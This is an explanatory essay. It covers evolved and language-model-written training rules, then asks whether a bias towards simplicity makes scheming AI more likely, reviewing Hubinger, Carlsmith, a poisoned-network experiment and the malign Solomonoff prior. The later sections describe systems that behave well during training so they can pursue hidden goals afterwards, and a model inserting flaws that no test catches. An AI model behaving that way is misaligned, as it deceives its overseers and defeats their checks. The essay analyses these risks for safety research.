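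In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could translate learning rules from neural networks into formulas. They trained several rules as networks, including one with 12 inputs, and describe these networks as almost completely uninterpretable. They then used evolution to search for formulas that gave the same outputs. The search did not work well for rules with many inputs or with a memory.

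### Training methods written by language models

Goldie and colleagues also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose learning rules as code. Such searches typically test tens of programs, whereas the search for Lion tested tens of thousands. Their searches found good rules with few tests, as long as they started from a good existing algorithm. This fits the earlier evidence that language models propose programs close to familiar code.

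In *CliffSearch* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models evolved optimisers for a small transformer in four separate runs. The best new optimiser in each run was a variant of Muon, such as MuonSOAP or MuonCauchyTrust. Readers who already know Muon will therefore find these optimisers easier to understand, however long the code is.

In two of the runs, the models also wrote and revised a theory for each program. A written theory gives people something to check, but a model can write a convincing explanation for a program that works for another reason. *CliffSearch* has a reviewing step that guards against some of these mistaken explanations. For example, one program improved on its parent mainly because it fixed a bug, and the reviewer did not count it as a new kind of optimiser.

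*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) let language models write complete training procedures, which did not have to use the standard components of reinforcement learning, and selected procedures by how well the agents performed. The best procedures were competitive with existing algorithms, but the paper's conclusions don't explain why they work.

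Other researchers restrict the language to keep the results readable. *OPTScientist* (2026) criticises unrestricted code search for producing invalid programs that are hard to audit. Its search uses a language for optimisers in which every program must declare the kinds of information it stores and the operations it applies to them. The language still covers momentum and the matrix operations that Lion's search lacked.

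Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvo*, used such a language to search for a memory system that lets a model answer questions about a long video. This is a component of an AI system, not a training method. The winning program has only seven lines. It always keeps the last four frames. It also saves earlier frames when the picture changes a lot or 16 seconds have passed, up to a limit of 64, and summarises the video in blocks of eight frames. When a question arrives, it retrieves the eight saved frames and four summaries that match best.

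This description is easy to follow, and Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system to confirm that the three kinds of memory help with different types of question. But they had divided memory into these three kinds before the search began. Some of the seven lines also call operations that need much more code, and the language model could write new operations during the search. The search scored programs on answer quality, storage, context length and speed, and did not reward short code.

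### Short by design or short by editing

A size limit can guarantee short rules, but it may exclude the best ones. PowerSign and AddSign came from a 2017 search over small formulas built from fixed ingredients, such as the gradient and its running average. That search could not change how the average was calculated, and Lion's way of calculating it is essential to the rule. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on an image model, PowerSign and AddSign both reached about 77.4% accuracy, below AdamW's 78.9% and Lion's 79.5%.

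*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) used a similar restriction with more success. Its search used no language model and could only produce weighted combinations of a few basic operations. The best one used the sign of the update, as Lion does, and beat Adam on image tasks. Any result of this search would have been compact, so we can infer little from its size about whether evolution prefers short rules.

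Goldie and colleagues translated networks into formulas using software that can balance accuracy against simplicity when choosing a formula. They consistently got better agents by taking the formula that matched the network most closely, even if it was longer.

The search that found Lion had no size limit and no reward for brevity. Even without its useless statements, the evolved program had 12 lines, three more than the version of AdamW it started from. It could be reduced to the six-line rule because it was code, which a program could check for useless statements and people could simplify by hand. The simplification took some skill and a few extra experiments, and Chen and colleagues list the need for manual work as a limitation of their method.

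## Would a stronger simplicity bias make hidden goals less likely?

The answer depends on which kind of simplicity the bias favours. Some writers on AI risk worry that training could produce a system that behaves well only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue a goal of its own. If training favours algorithms that are short as code, such a system might be easier to find than an honest one, because almost any goal, including a very simple one, could lead it to behave this way. It might be harder to find if training favours functions whose outputs change little between similar inputs, because it would behave well in training and very differently afterwards.

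*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term "schemer" for a system that acts as its designers want during training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer and an honest system can give identical outputs on every training example. Which one training produces then depends on the inductive bias of the training process, because both fit the data equally well.

### A short goal and a long one

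As Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), an edited talk, a bias towards simplicity could favour schemers. He measures a network's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that its weights carry out. He divides this algorithm into a model of the world, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Any system that performs well needs a good world model and a good procedure, so he treats these as equally long in every case. Only the goal differs:

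- A system with the intended goal built in has to state that goal in full.
- A system that follows a pointer to the intended goal, such as "whatever this person wants", needs enough detail to make the pointer right in every situation.
- A schemer needs only some long-term goal, such as having as many gold coins as possible.

If the designers want something more complicated, the first two descriptions get longer and the schemer's stays the same. Once the intended goal is complicated enough, the schemer has the shortest code, so a stronger bias towards short code makes schemers more likely.

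A schemer also has to work out that it should play along during training. Hubinger argues that this reasoning takes time when the network runs but adds nothing to the description of the weights, because it follows from a long-term goal and an understanding of training that the other systems have too.

For the same reason, a bias towards fast algorithms would make schemers less likely. But Hubinger expects developers to avoid such a bias because it makes systems generalise badly. His evidence is an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new data. This is weak evidence about speed, because the smaller models had fewer weights and also did less calculation.

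The argument also assumes that training ends at much the same solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view, citing grokking and the match between gradient descent and random sampling on small tasks. As evidence against it, he notes that copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes performed very differently on new tasks.

### How many bits would a hidden goal save?

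Carlsmith doubts that code length is the right measure of simplicity, since it depends on the programming language. He prefers to count the parameters (weights) that a network uses for an algorithm. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more for other work that earns reward, so training may favour it.

Carlsmith also warns against calling schemers simple just because there are many possible ones. Their number would make the group more probable under some priors, but it wouldn't make any one schemer's algorithm shorter. He suspects that the theoretical bound linking a function's probability to its complexity is trivial in a similar way. That worry is fair for a complicated map, as in the random-matrix example, but less so for a simple one. He finds the LZ complexity measurements more substantive than the theory.

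He then estimates how much a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out would save at most a millionth of the model. But a schemer needs these concepts anyway, because it has to understand what its designers want in order to fake it. The only possible saving is in the pointer that turns a concept into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient pointer takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

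Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on how the bias works. If simplicity matters because spare parameters can be used to earn reward elsewhere, saving 50 in a trillion makes little difference. But if training in effect samples from a prior that falls as 2^−K, each bit saved doubles the odds, and 50 bits would make the schemer about 10^15 times as likely. Hubinger also measures the gap in bits and says its size is unclear. He thinks developers might easily overcome a gap of 10 bits, but a gap of 10,000 could require fundamental changes to training.

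The 50-bit saving also leaves out anything a schemer has to add. The main argument Carlsmith knows of against expecting schemers is that they need extra reasoning, for example to decide to play along with training. Unlike Hubinger, he thinks this reasoning could take extra parameters as well as extra time. A small number of extra parameters would be enough to cancel a saving of 50 bits.

If training very strongly favoured simple goals, it should also produce the simplest long-term goal of all, even one unrelated to the task. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, though he is sceptical of this. One could reply that concepts used often in training are simpler to turn into goals, but that would help the intended goal too. A strong preference for simplicity could even remove the motive for scheming, because a schemer cooperates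 with training partly to protect its goal, which is pointless if training will keep simplifying that goal anyway.

Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other systems, but that the difference may be very small. In *New report*, the post that introduced his work, he still calls scheming a "worryingly plausible" result of training advanced, goal-directed systems with standard methods.

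### Does a fixed size make a difference?

Critics reply that results about program search don't carry over to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. Every candidate is equally long and equally fast, so on this view a preference for short or fast programs would not favor any candidate over another.

The critics look instead at the biases researchers have observed in networks, and think these count against schemers. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little between similar inputs, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. The critics also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that one could swap without changing the rest. If a network's goals are only patterns in its behaviour, there may be no separate descriptions of goals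 to compare.

A learner can favour short algorithms even if all its candidates are equally long. Buzaglo and colleagues explained that shorter algorithms leave more bits or weights free to vary, so more of the candidates implement them. Running time can also vary, since a language model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps on harder problems.

On this answer, networks still prefer short algorithms, but only those that are short in the network's own representation. Parity can be written as a short Python program, yet networks rarely learn it. Hubinger ranks goals by how long they take to write in code, so that ranking is weak evidence about which goals are simple for a network to represent.

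The critics' point about similar inputs is also incomplete, because a system that changes its behaviour in response to one clear cue resembles "copy the first bit", which networks learn easily. The bias would work more strongly against a change that depends on many small details at once, as parity does. The harder it is to recognise the end of training, the more likely a schemer would be to need this second kind of change.

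### Networks trained to fail on new images

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) compares the complexity of networks that generalise well and badly. The method starts from a trained network's weights and measures how far they can move in many random directions before the outputs change by more than a small amount. It uses these distances to estimate the probability that random initial weights would land in the region around the trained weights where the outputs stay nearly the same. The lower this probability, the more bits it takes to specify the network.

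They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version that was also rewarded for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended up in a smaller region, so it was more complex by this measure. The difference was visible even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger region, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps.

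This suggests that behaving well on the training data and badly elsewhere can require extra bits, in which case a stronger simplicity bias would make such behaviour less likely. But the poisoned network was trained to make mistakes on particular images, and those mistakes need not follow from any short rule, whereas all the bad behaviour of Hubinger's schemer follows from a short goal. Scherlis and Belrose did not test a system like that, and say only that they hope such estimates could eventually help detect scheming.

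The method is also too imprecise to detect a difference of 50 bits. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, it gives a probability of one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. Writing out the model's 31 million weights at 32 bits each would take only about 1 billion bits. Scherlis and Belrose note that the basic method usually underestimates the size of the region by a huge factor. They improved the method, but don't know how close the new estimates are to the truth.

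Researchers have tested the argument's general premises more directly than its premises about goals. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues support the claim that small networks have a simplicity bias that largely survives training, though parity shows that this bias doesn't simply follow code length. But Hubinger and Carlsmith compare the lengths of goals only in thought experiments, not in trained networks. Their comparison also assumes that a goal is a separate part of the network, which Carlsmith doubts.

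### Agents inside a short program

An ideal program search has a similar problem. Because Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, Paul Christiano argued, it could favour programs that contain agents with aims of their own. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops his argument, which runs as follows:

1. A very short program can simulate a whole universe, because simple laws can have complicated results.
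2. If the simulation runs for long enough, intelligent agents may evolve in it.
3. The agents realise that people in other universes might use Solomonoff's prior to make decisions, and that some part of their own universe might determine the program's output.
4. They take control of that part and use it to make accurate predictions of our data, so their program keeps its weight as more data arrive.
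5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they change the prediction to suit their aims.

The simulation could be a very short program. In some languages, the rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, take as little as six bytes. The post estimates that adding a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading one cell would bring the total to about 16 bytes, though it allows for up to 1,000. By contrast, it estimates that predicting the circumstances of an important decision in our world would take a program of at least a million bytes.

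The agents would also have an advantage over a program that tries to predict everything. They need to predict well only in universes that use a version of the prior in which their program is short. The post guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes do. The agents can also concentrate on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together, these restrictions give them an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

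*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a program can predict honestly and then switch without containing an instruction to switch, because the agents in it decide to do so while it runs, much as Hubinger's schemer decides to play along. This is a reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that stays honest. In both arguments, the description stays short because it does not include the reasoning that leads to the harmful behaviour.

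The bound on the total loss of Solomonoff's learner doesn't rule out hidden goals. Giving the right answer a probability of only 0.1% adds about 10 bits to the loss. If the shortest honest program is a million bytes (eight million bits) long, the bound allows many such errors, and one could spoil an important decision.

The argument assumes that the agents would consider the project worth an enormous amount of computation and could guess which part of their universe determines the output. Critics object that the agents could have no evidence about which part it is, because the rule that produces the output need not leave any trace inside the simulation. The post suggests that the agents could use many likely places at once. Experiments can't settle the disagreement because nobody can compute the prior.

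### Time limits and readable code

Penalizing programs for running time weakens the argument. If agents needed 10^60 steps to evolve and take control, Levin's ranking would add a penalty of about 200 bits to their program. That is more than the 30 to 40 bits they gain by choosing their targets, but little compared with a program of eight million bits. An honest program that simulated our universe would receive a similar penalty.

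A hard time limit is much more effective. The search that found Lion allowed each candidate at most 20 minutes on one chip, far too little to simulate the evolution of intelligent life. But a time limit doesn't rule out every kind of hidden goal. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes, a fast way to solve a problem may be to search for a neural network and then use it. That network might itself have hidden goals.

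Reading the code of a simulated universe would not reveal the agents' aims. The code would contain only the laws, the starting pattern and the rule for reading the output, so a reader would have to run the program and study what evolved. But the reader could still reject the program, because there is no obvious reason for a tool that predicts what someone will type to simulate another universe.

The programs that practical searches return are much easier to check. The rock-paper-scissors program for people keeps 33 numbers in memory and updates them by fixed rules after each round, so a reader can confirm that it contains no search for ways to achieve a long-term goal. But when a language model proposes the code, the model could have a hidden goal and write code with a flaw that no test catches. A careful reader might find that flaw in a short program, but would learn little about what the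 model will propose next.
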